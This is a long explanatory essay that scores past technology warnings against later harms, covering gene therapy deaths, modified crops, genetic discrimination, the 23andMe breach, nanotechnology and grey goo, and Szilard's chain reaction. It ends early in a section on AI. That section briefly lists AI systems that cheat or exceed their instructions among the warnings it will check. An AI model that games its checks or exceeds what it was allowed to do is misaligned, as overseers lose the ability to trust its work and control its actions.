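By then the NIH had tried to calm people down. Its director, Harold Varmus, had asked a panel of scientists to review the field. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that the NIH had approved 106 studies and 597 people had received new genes, but no study had shown that the treatment worked. The panel blamed scientists and their sponsors for overselling the results and warned that companies were using premature trials to attract investors.

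The full report, which NIH published that December, also contained two warnings about safety:

- High doses of adenovirus, a common cold virus that researchers use to carry genes, had caused severe inflammation in patients with cystic fibrosis. Researchers had underestimated the reaction.
- Retroviruses, which insert their genes into a patient's chromosomes, "theoretically pose a risk for leukemic transformation" if doctors give large doses repeatedly.

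Both kinds of virus had seriously injured patients by 2002.

The panel did not ask for trials to stop. It thought some dangers would appear only in human studies, because animals often react differently from people. Industry researchers still complained about the report's tone, Kathryn Brown wrote in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. Debbie Strickland reported for BioWorld Today that Varmus told gene therapists in June 1999 that their field had responded with more basic research and more restraint, three months before a trial volunteer died.

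### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, had a mild form of OTC deficiency, a disorder in which the liver can't properly clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and medicine usually controlled it. He volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested only safety and was not expected to help him, hoping it would help babies with the severe form, most of whom die young.

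The researchers used adenovirus to carry a working OTC gene to the liver, and gave each group of volunteers a higher dose than the last. The first 17 volunteers had fevers, aches and abnormal blood test results. On 13 September 1999 the researchers infused about 38 trillion virus particles into the artery that supplied Gelsinger's liver. He became confused and jaundiced within about 18 hours. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died 98 hours after the infusion. An NIH review suggested that the dose had overwhelmed his liver and spread to the rest of his body.

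Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*, describes several warning signs that came before the infusion:

| What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|
| In December 1995, members of the NIH committee that reviewed the trial questioned treating people with mild disease and infusing the virus straight into the liver | The committee approved the trial 12 to 1, with four abstentions. The researchers agreed to use an ordinary vein, then went back to the liver at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the committee never heard about it |
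| Monkeys had died after about 17 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight | The researchers left the deaths out of the consent form |
| Earlier volunteers had liver reactions serious enough to require a halt under the trial's own rules | The trial continued, and the researchers did not notify the FDA promptly |
| Gelsinger's liver function fell short of the trial's minimum on the day | The researchers went ahead |

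The trial's leading scientist, James Wilson, had helped found Genovo, which had the right to sell his discoveries. He and his family owned 30 percent of the company, which gave his institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form mentioned this interest in one sentence, without amounts. A university committee had worried about the arrangement in 1995. The draft minutes of one meeting included a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version did not.

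Wilson said that money played no part in any clinical decision, and nobody has proved otherwise. The university maintained that the death was not foreseeable. The evidence partly supports this, because another volunteer had received the same dose without serious harm, and monkeys given that dose had only minor liver damage. Nobody could have known that Gelsinger in particular would react so badly, but if the researchers had followed their own rules, the trial would have stopped before his turn. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital paid the government just over $1 million to settle claims that they had made false statements about the trial. They did not admit to the claims, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005).

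After the death, the NIH reminded other researchers to report serious problems in their trials and received nearly 700 reports. Researchers had filed only 39 on time. Many of the patients were already dying of cancer, so most of the reports probably don't describe injuries from gene therapy. But with so few filed on time, the NIH could not have noticed a pattern.

The public had worried about other dangers. Steinbrook notes long-standing fears that altered genes might spread disease or damage the environment. In 1983 dozens of religious leaders called for a ban on changing genes that children inherit. The fear of spreading disease turned out to be misplaced, but it led the NIH to create the committee whose members asked the right questions about Gelsinger's trial.

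### How an inserted gene can start a cancer

Babies with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID) have a faulty copy of a gene called *IL2RG*. They can't make working T cells, the white blood cells that direct the immune system, and without treatment they usually die of infections in their first year. In 1999 doctors in Paris began giving such babies a working copy of the gene, and a team in London followed. For some of the children, the treatment led to leukaemia:

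1. The doctors took blood-forming cells from the baby's bone marrow and infected them with a disabled retrovirus carrying *IL2RG*.
2. In each cell, the virus inserted the gene into the chromosomes at an unpredictable place.
3. The inserted stretch of DNA ended in viral sequences containing an enhancer, which increases the activity of nearby genes, even ones thousands of DNA letters away.
4. In a few cells, the stretch landed near *LMO2*, a gene that young blood cells normally switch off as they mature into T cells. The enhancer kept it on, and the cells went on multiplying.
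5. Over several years, a descendant of one of these cells collected further mutations and became leukaemia.

In Paris, gene therapy for SCID-X1, an inherited immune deficiency, worked for nine of ten children, but four of the nine developed leukaemia 31 to 68 months after treatment (*Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1*, 2008). Across Paris and London, six of 20 children developed leukaemia, and 18 of the 20 were still alive when Briassouli, Marinakis and colleagues reviewed the results in *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies* (2026).

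Scientists had known about this mechanism since the early 1980s, when they found that a chicken retrovirus causes cancer by switching on a neighbouring gene. *Retroviral Vectors*, a later review, explains that researchers nevertheless considered the risk from disabled viruses rather low. Nobody had seen one cause cancer this way in animals or patients. Anson (2004), in *The use of retroviral vectors for gene therapy*, judged the leukaemias "qualitatively, if not quantitatively, predictable".

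A rough calculation shows why the number was so hard to predict. Suppose a baby receives 10 million modified cells, and an insertion anywhere within a stretch of 30,000 letters around *LMO2* can switch it on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so a random insertion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing there, and about 100 of the baby's cells would carry such an insertion. Each baby was therefore almost certain to receive some dangerous cells, but nobody could estimate how likely one of them was to survive and pick up the other mutations. The insertions also weren't random, because researchers found in 2003 that this type of virus tends to insert at the beginnings of active genes, and *LMO2* is active in the cells the doctors had treated.

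A possible remedy had existed since 1986, when Eli Gilboa's laboratory described a "self-inactivating" retrovirus that loses its enhancer when it inserts itself, though early versions were hard to produce in useful quantities. Doctors adopted the design after the leukaemias, and none of the first nine X-SCID patients treated with it developed leukaemia, according to *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy*.

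Haste is harder to blame for these injuries than for Gelsinger's death. The babies were likely to die without treatment. For those without a matched donor, the usual alternative was a transplant from a partly matched one, which was riskier than a matched transplant. The doctors underestimated a danger they knew about, but they still saved most of the children.

### Successes and deaths up to 2026

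Gene therapy did eventually work. The FDA approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, one for spinal muscular atrophy (Zolgensma) in 2019 and two for sickle cell disease in 2023. A newer headline in BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* reports the approval of a treatment for hearing loss. In October 2026 the FDA published guidance on approving therapies that need a different version for each group of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*).

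Many of the newer treatments use adeno-associated virus (AAV), which is unrelated to adenovirus and provokes a milder immune reaction at low doses. Wilson returned to laboratory work after Gelsinger's death, and his team discovered the type of AAV used in Zolgensma. In 2018 he and his colleagues reported that very high doses of a similar virus had severely poisoned monkeys and piglets, and he left the advisory board of a company planning high doses. By the end of 2021, four boys had died in another company's high-dose trial for a muscle disease. In 2025, two teenagers with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving an FDA-approved AAV therapy.

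Other harms have been harder to foresee. In September 2025 a girl under four, the first patient to receive the gene therapy CAP-002, died about 65 hours after the infusion, with swelling in her brain and badly damaged blood vessels. The developer, Capsida, had altered the virus used in the therapy so that it could cross from the blood into the brain. Her dose was about half the highest one that monkeys had received without apparent harm. Researchers then repeated the monkey study with a higher dose and different protective drugs, and examined the brains after three days instead of months. They found swelling, and one monkey died. According to Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), which summarises a report in the New England Journal of Medicine, the two studies differed too much to show why the first had missed the danger.

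Cancer has also returned as a concern. Seven of the 67 boys in trials of Skysona, a therapy for a rare brain disease, had developed blood cancers by 2024. The therapy's virus was self-inactivating, but the designers had added a strong switch to turn on the therapeutic gene. Novartis has confirmed nine reports of tumours in patients treated with Zolgensma (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). Thousands of children have had the drug and some would have developed tumours anyway, so the reports don't establish a cause. In August 2026 the FDA halted a trial of a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disorder, for the second time that year after investigators found masses on five patients' spines (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*).

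### Fears about eating modified crops

Farmers began planting modified crops widely in 1996. Most of these crops were engineered to survive a weedkiller or to make a protein that kills insects. An American professor had coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to The New York Times in 1992.

Alarm about eating genetically modified crops peaked in Britain. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a respected biochemist at a research institute in Aberdeen, said on television that modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The Royal Society reviewed his work the following year and found it flawed in design and analysis. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients anyway, and the European Union approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004.

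The largest review, published by the US National Academies in 2016, covered about 900 studies and found no convincing evidence that approved modified crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten modified crops for twenty years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very few. The trends showed no sign of a difference caused by the crops. This comparison would probably have revealed a large effect but could have missed a small one.

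One food risk from modified crops was real. Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Julie Nordlee and colleagues reported in 1996 that blood from eight of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the new protein. Pioneer dropped the soybean before selling any.

Misplaced fear also did harm. In 2002, Zambia refused genetically modified maize sent as food aid when more than two million of its people were short of food.

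### Resistant weeds, drifting weedkiller and seed prices

The less famous warnings were more accurate. In *Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest* (1990), Rebecca Goldburg and colleagues, writing for a group of environmental and farming organisations, predicted that crops able to survive weedkillers would make farmers more dependent on chemicals and encourage resistant weeds.

Weeds become resistant to weedkillers by natural selection. Suppose one weed in a billion can survive glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold with its modified seeds, and spraying kills 99 percent of the others. The proportion of resistant plants then rises about a hundredfold each season, reaching roughly one in eleven after four seasons. Real fields change more slowly because seeds from earlier years lie dormant in the soil and sprout later.

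Monsanto's scientists argued in 1997 that weeds were unlikely to develop resistance to glyphosate, partly because the trait had been difficult to engineer into crops. Australian researchers had already found resistant ryegrass. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware in 2000, four years after the modified soybeans went on sale, and more than 50 weed species have since evolved resistance somewhere in the world.

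Monsanto responded with crops that could also survive dicamba, an older weedkiller known to evaporate and drift onto neighbouring fields. It began selling the seeds in 2015, before regulators had approved a version of dicamba meant to drift less, which was a clearer case of commercial haste than anything in the food scare. Some farmers illegally sprayed older versions. In 2017 drifting dicamba damaged about 3.6 million acres of American soybeans, according to estimates collected by Kevin Bradley of the University of Missouri. Documents from a peach grower's lawsuit showed that Monsanto had expected thousands of complaints.

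The sociologist Jack Kloppenburg warned in *First the Seed* (1988) that biotechnology and patents would give a few companies control over seeds. From 2018 to 2020, Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, and Corteva together supplied the seed for about 72 percent of American maize acreage and 66 percent of soybean acreage, according to the US Department of Agriculture. The department also found that prices for modified seed rose 463 percent between 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose 56 percent. Part of the increase reflects better seed, since farmers chose to buy it and often got higher yields or used less insecticide.

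An early warning that modified crops could harm monarch butterflies was right about the species at risk but wrong about the mechanism. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported that pollen from insect-killing maize poisoned monarch caterpillars in the laboratory. Field studies two years later found that very few caterpillars encountered enough pollen to be harmed. Meanwhile, farmers growing glyphosate-resistant crops were killing the milkweed that the caterpillars eat. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the Midwest lost 58 percent of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Researchers still disagree about how much this contributed to the butterfly's decline.

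### Genetic discrimination

As the Human Genome Project advanced, many Americans feared that insurers and employers would use genetic tests to reject people who were still healthy. In 1996 Virginia Lapham and colleagues reported that 22 percent of 332 members of support groups for genetic conditions believed a health insurer had refused to cover them or a relative because of the condition. But many of these families included people who were already ill, and American insurers at the time often refused sick people, whatever the cause of their illness.

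Mark Hall and Stephen Rich reported in 2000 that they had found almost no cases of health insurers discriminating against healthy people because of their genes, including in states without a law against it. Employers had discriminated at least occasionally. In 2002 the railway Burlington Northern Santa Fe agreed to pay $2.2 million after secretly testing workers with wrist injuries for a genetic trait.

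Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, by 414 to 1 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. It bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information. The federal agency that handles job discrimination has since received a few hundred complaints a year under the law, well under 1 percent of its total. Many of them concern questions about family medical history.

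This could be a prevented harm or a false alarm. Hall and Rich's comparison suggests a false alarm, but few people had taken genetic tests by 2000, so insurers had little to use. Life insurance, which the law doesn't cover, better shows what insurers do when they are free to choose. In Australia, researchers collected cases of life insurers refusing people or charging them more because of test results, and in 2024 the government said it would ban the practice. The American fear therefore had some basis, though the size of the risk is unknown. The fear also did harm by leading some people to avoid useful tests. Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, said that about a third of the people offered a test for breast cancer risk in an NIH study declined because of worries about insurance.

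### The 23andMe breach

The largest known harm from consumer genetic testing was a 2023 data breach at 23andMe, which sold tests by post and offered to connect customers who shared DNA. A hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts. The matching service showed each customer's relatives, so the hacker could collect information on 6.9 million people, according to BNN Bloomberg's *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for US$6M* (2026). Someone then offered lists of customers with Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale online.

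The attackers who breached 23andMe tried stolen passwords, a well-known method. Requiring customers to give a second proof of identity would have stopped most of these attempts, but the company did so only after the breach. Like the early internet companies, it had a reason to keep logging in easy.

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and sold its customers' saliva samples and data to a nonprofit created by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki (Smalley, 2026, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*). A judge approved $46.75 million for victims of the company's data breach (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims*). That would be less than $7 each if all 6.9 million claimed.

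The 2008 law does not address the theft of genetic data. George Annas, a professor of health law, came closer to anticipating this risk in 1993, when he called a person's DNA a coded "future diary" and proposed strict privacy rules for organisations that store it. He did not predict that one customer could expose the data of hundreds of relatives who had never shared their own passwords.

### Scoring the fears and the warnings

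| Public fear | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy spreads new diseases | False alarm | No known outbreak in more than 35 years |
| Doctors alter genes that children inherit | Undecided | He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in China in 2018; any harm to them is unknown |
| Modified food makes people ill | False alarm | Strong for approved crops |
| Insurers and employers reject healthy people because of their genes | Undecided | Few early cases, but life insurers have done it |

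| Specialists' warning | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High doses of adenovirus cause dangerous inflammation (1995) | Hit | Gelsinger's death |
| Retroviruses cause leukaemia (1995) | Hit | Six of 20 children, after one treatment each |
| Crops that survive weedkiller lead to resistant weeds (1990) | Hit | More than 50 species resistant to glyphosate |
| A few companies control seeds (1988) | Hit | Two companies supply most American maize and soybean seed |
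| Stored DNA threatens privacy (1993) | Hit, though the mechanism was new | 23andMe |
| Soybeans with a Brazil nut gene cause allergic reactions (1996) | Prevented harm | Pioneer dropped the product |
| Modified potatoes damage health (1998) | False alarm | Flawed experiment |
| Modified pollen wipes out monarchs (1999) | False alarm | Too little pollen in the field |

Six of the eight specialist warnings were right, a precision of 75 percent. None of the four public fears has clearly come true, so their precision is between 0 and 50 percent. Mazur found a gap in the same direction, but this one is probably too wide, because people remember specialists who turned out to be right more readily than others, such as Pusztai and Losey.

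Governments responded more readily to the public's fears than to specialists' warnings. The United States passed a federal law and Europe halted new crop approvals, while the warnings about adenovirus and resistant weeds changed little until after the harm occurred. Pioneer did act on a specialist's warning, but it was in an unusually good position to do so because it could test for the danger with a few blood samples and had not yet sold any of the soybeans.

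## Nanotechnology: warnings based on the promoters' own claims

Specialists who warned about gene therapy and modified crops mostly wrote about viruses and seeds that already existed. The best-known warning about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, was about a machine that nobody had built, and the man who made its dangers famous was also its chief promoter.

The chance that a future technology causes harm is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it does harm if it arrives. Suppose promoters are 90 percent sure that their machine will work within twenty years. A critic who believes them, and who thinks a working machine would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, puts the risk at 18 percent. If the critic was right about the danger but the machine really had a 1 percent chance of working, the risk was 0.2 percent. Critics who rely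 on a promoter's forecast repeat its errors, and they may overlook the hazards of what companies are already making.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything by putting other molecules exactly in place. They could also copy themselves. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In under two days they would outweigh the Earth, though he noted that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

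A chapter on dangers warned that tough, bacteria-like machines might escape and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. The book gave it only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but an article in Omni magazine spread the idea the same year.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea of grey goo to a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired, he warned that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could all copy themselves, and that small groups could make them from knowledge alone. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

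Physicists had earlier persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, but he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". But a molecule that switches a current is very different from a machine that builds copies of itself, and Joy relied largely on Drexler for the rest of his case about assemblers. He accepted Drexler's forecast almost entirely, although he thought Drexler's safeguards were naive and that Drexler underestimated the dangers.

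### Whether assemblers could work

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were impossible. He and Drexler debated this in letters published in Chemical & Engineering News as *Nanotechnology*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

Smalley first objected that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would push whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes do in living cells.

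Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Without water, he argued, Drexler would need a chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler described factories with conveyors and computer-controlled arms, and cited calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but seldom the intended one.

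Both men had a stake in the answer. Smalley had campaigned for a national research programme and feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for it. Drexler argued that assemblers would be so powerful that failing to develop them would amount to disarmament, so his warning was also a case for funding his project. According to The New Atlantis (2004), the two had talked past each other, and nobody had yet made a scientific case against Drexler that held up.

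In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had argued that factories without free-roaming, self-copying machines would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to do the hard engineering a runaway copier would need. He still believed a runaway copier was physically possible, but he worried more about people deliberately building weapons. He regretted the catchy name, and wrote that in 1986 he had feared readers would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks.

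Joy expected assemblers within twenty years, but none had been built by 2020, so his warning looks like a false alarm. Smalley's argument that assemblers were impossible probably doesn't explain their absence. Drexler complained in 2003 that this belief had held back American work, but no other country built an assembler either, including several that spent heavily on nanotechnology. Drexler's original warning had no date and has been neither confirmed nor refuted, so it deserves little credit as a prediction.

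### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

By 2000, companies were making carbon nanotubes, sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tubes hundreds or thousands of times thinner than a hair. They are strong, light and slow to break down. Asbestos fibres are also thin and durable, and they cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen. In 1998 the journal Science ran a news article titled "Nanotubes: The Next Asbestos?"

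Warnings of this kind were hard to communicate. When Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, British newspapers reported that he feared grey goo. He wrote the next year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the scenario. He was worried about tiny particles getting into people's bodies and the environment.

In June 2003, soon after those headlines, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the field. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), predicted many benefits. It also called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to control exposure. It advised factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous until more was known.

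In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos. They injected 50 micrograms of fibres into the abdomens of ordinary laboratory mice, where the lining resembles that of the chest, and looked for inflammation a day and a week later. *Mesothelioma*, a review of the research on nanotubes and asbestos, gives the sizes of the samples.

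| Material injected | Fibre length | Marked inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Short nanotubes | 1–5 micrometres | No |
| Tangled nanotubes | 5–20 micrometres | No |
| Long nanotubes, first sample | 24 percent over 15 micrometres | Yes |
| Long nanotubes, second sample | 84 percent over 15 micrometres | Yes |
| Short asbestos | 4.5 percent over 15 micrometres | No |
| Long asbestos | 50 percent over 15 micrometres | Yes |
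| Carbon black (soot-like particles) | Not a fibre | No |

Length mattered because the immune cells that clear away debris can't swallow a fibre much longer than themselves. As they keep trying, they release chemicals that inflame the surrounding tissue.

The study put the fibres directly into the abdomen, whereas workers would breathe them in, and *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* points out that it did not follow the mice to see whether the inflammation became cancer. Other studies did test for cancer. *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes*, a 2012 study of mice bred to be prone to cancer, found lethal mesothelioma in 4 of 20 animals given 3 micrograms of nanotubes and 17 of 20 given 30 micrograms. *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* reports that long nanotubes injected into the chest cavity of ordinary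 mice caused mesothelioma in 10 to 25 percent, compared with 9 percent for asbestos.

Inhaling the tubes is the more realistic test. One thick, straight type caused lung cancer but not mesothelioma in rats that inhaled it, according to *Assessment of Pristine Carbon Nanotubes Toxicity in Rodent Models*. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classed that type as possibly carcinogenic to humans in 2014. *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System* (Barbarino and Giordano, 2021) explains that the agency had too little evidence to classify the others.

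No human cancer has been confirmed as caused by nanotubes. This is only mildly reassuring, because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure and few people worked with nanotubes before the 2000s. Animal studies support the warning well for long, stiff nanotubes, but it remains undecided for people. If the warning is right, early caution may still prevent the harm. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended an exposure limit of one microgram per cubic metre of air.

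### Whether grey goo cost anything

A Greenpeace campaigner who had worked on nanotechnology said his organisation should have spent less time on the "ology" and more on working out which things were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. Hilary Sutcliffe quotes him in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* and argues that regulators also went wrong by starting from what scientists and businesses promised to deliver.

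One result was that people often defined nanomaterials as anything with features under 100 nanometres, which Sutcliffe calls a poor guide to risk. The Edinburgh study supports her view. The tubes in its second long sample averaged 165 nanometres across, so most of them would probably fall outside that definition, but they still caused inflammation in the mice.

This is weak evidence that grey goo delayed anything. The campaigner was talking about the whole nanotechnology brand and giving an impression from memory. Toxicologists were testing nanotubes on animals by 2004, while newspapers were still writing about goo. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, reports that nanoparticle safety was the one issue that drew broad agreement among people who wrote about the ethics of the field. The goo headlines may even have helped bring about the Royal Society's review.

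### The argument against speculative warnings

In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel accused critics of "criti-hype", or adopting promoters' exaggerations. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his charge to warnings about AI. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later complained that researchers who say they care about harm often study fashionable technologies that few people use yet.

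The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had made a fuller version of the argument about nanotechnology. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, was attacking claims about human enhancement, such as immortality and mind-reading machines, but his reasoning fits grey goo just as well:

1. A writer says that if some technology becomes possible, a certain problem will follow. This is often true.
2. The writer goes on to discuss the problem as something that needs attention now, and the "if" disappears.
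3. Nobody has shown that the technology is likely.
4. People have only so much time for ethical questions, so the imagined problem takes time away from real ones.

Nordmann concluded that people should first ask why they ought to believe the promise. He thought enhancement had distracted ethicists from the brain electrodes that doctors were already implanting in patients, which can change mood as well as movement. Two years later, he and Arie Rip wrote that ethicists tended to play along with promoters' grand visions, according to Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009).

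One of Nordmann's examples shows how easily people can drop the "if" from a forecast. According to notes from a workshop, paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute through a brain implant in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and "a similar rate of progress" might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. If the 40 bits date from 2006, adding the same amount each year gives 173 bits a minute by 2020, while multiplying by the same factor each year gives about 1.4 million. Speech carries very roughly 2,300, so the forecast depended almost entirely on whether the reader assumed linear or exponential growth.

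The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth steps. The third has to be checked for each technology. The fourth is a claim about how attention works, and Nordmann offered little evidence for it.

### Replies

Defenders of speculation answer that a disaster can be bad enough to deserve attention even if it is unlikely. Suppose that in 2000 grey goo had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all six billion people alive. The expected toll, the chance multiplied by the deaths, would be 6,000, as many as a serious industrial hazard might kill. This is a good reason not to ignore small probabilities, but the calculation is useful only if someone can estimate the probability. If the chance was one in a billion, the expected toll was six, and nobody in 2000 had grounds for preferring one figure to the other. Anyone can also invent a disaster large enough that its expected toll exceeds that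 of every real problem.

Some far-fetched forecasts come true, or nearly so. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. This came later than the workshop had forecast, but the forecast was much closer than Nordmann's scorn suggested. He was right that such devices don't read thoughts, since they pick up the brain's signals to the muscles used in speech. He also objected to Nick Bostrom's 2006 argument that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, a possibility that looks far less speculative now.

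Speculation can be useful even when the forecast is wrong. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it lets people raise questions they would otherwise not ask. Drexler's own field, molecular manufacturing, is a modest example, because researchers had begun to drop small self-copying machines from their designs by the early 1990s.

Some writers take a middle position. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, allows extreme examples in moral theory if the theory is meant to cover them, but finds them harder to justify in practical ethics, where they can divert attention from urgent problems. An article for the Oxford Martin School suggests that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the less practical advice they should give. By that standard, Drexler was entitled to describe grey goo, but Joy needed much better evidence before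 asking scientists to stop work.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

According to Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*, people compared Joy's essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. That warning also began as speculation. Drexler likewise compared his studies to the calculations physicists made before the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which features atomic bombs. In September 1933, as a refugee in London, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon thought of a way to do it. If an atom hit by one neutron released two neutrons, those could hit two more atoms, and the number of reactions would double at each step. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ atoms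 would have reacted, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the 80 doublings take about a millionth of a second.

He did not know which element would behave this way. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. His experiments on likely elements failed, and in December 1938 he wrote to the navy suggesting that it drop the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin obtained the results that led physicists to realise that neutrons could split uranium atoms.

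Szilard now wanted physicists to keep their work on uranium secret. He recalled that Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and, when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if you may die of it. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn, at Columbia University, found that each splitting atom released about two neutrons. Fermi's group and a team in Paris also detected extra neutrons that spring. In August, Einstein signed the letter, which Szilard had largely drafted. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to Joy, quotes the letter's call for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action". The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945.

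Szilard and Drexler both calculated the doubling correctly, but their predictions depended on whether the step that had to repeat was possible. By the spring of 1939, rival laboratories, including that of Fermi, who had doubted it, had measured that step in Szilard's chain reaction. Drexler could point to living cells, which copy themselves, but Smalley objected that they do so in water and with the chemistry of life. Nobody had built an artificial assembler that made even one full copy of itself.

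| Warning | What it assumed | Independent evidence at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1933–34 | Some element releases two neutrons for each one it absorbs | None | It came true |
| Einstein and Szilard, 1939 | Uranium can sustain a chain reaction | Neutron measurements in New York and Paris | It came true |
| Drexler, 1986 | Machines can copy themselves in the wild | Living cells, which work differently | No such machine |
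| Joy, 2000 | Assemblers arrive by about 2020 | Progress in molecular circuits, a different technology | No assembler |
| Nanotubes act like asbestos, 1998 | Factories make long, durable tubes | Tubes on sale; decades of asbestos research | True in animals, undecided in people |

Szilard kept both of his warnings out of the newspapers, so neither counts as an early warning for scoring. They are still an awkward case for anyone who wants evidence first, because people following that rule would have dismissed him in 1934, when he was right. But his actions that year cost little. He filed a patent, kept it secret and looked for the element. He asked a government to act only after he had counted the neutrons.

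## Artificial intelligence: early warnings checked against harms up to 2026

Like Drexler, some of the people who gave the best-known early warnings about artificial intelligence were also building it. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote one in 2016 and another in 2018. Critics often call such warnings a kind of advertising. Several are now old enough to check against what has happened since.

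The fairest warnings to check date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because later ones often describe harms that had already begun. Five of these earlier warnings concern election deepfakes, machine-written disinformation, hacking, emotional dependence on chatbots, and systems that cheat or exceed their instructions. Because these five are famous, they probably make AI warnings in general look more accurate than they were.

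### Election deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The name came to cover all realistic fake images, video and audio of real people. Politicians soon worried most about elections. In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a fake released on the eve of a vote could swing the result before anyone had time to expose it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) predicted that manipulated videos would matter most in authoritarian states, but said they might also make truthful debate harder in democracies. The US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, with the 2020 election in mind.

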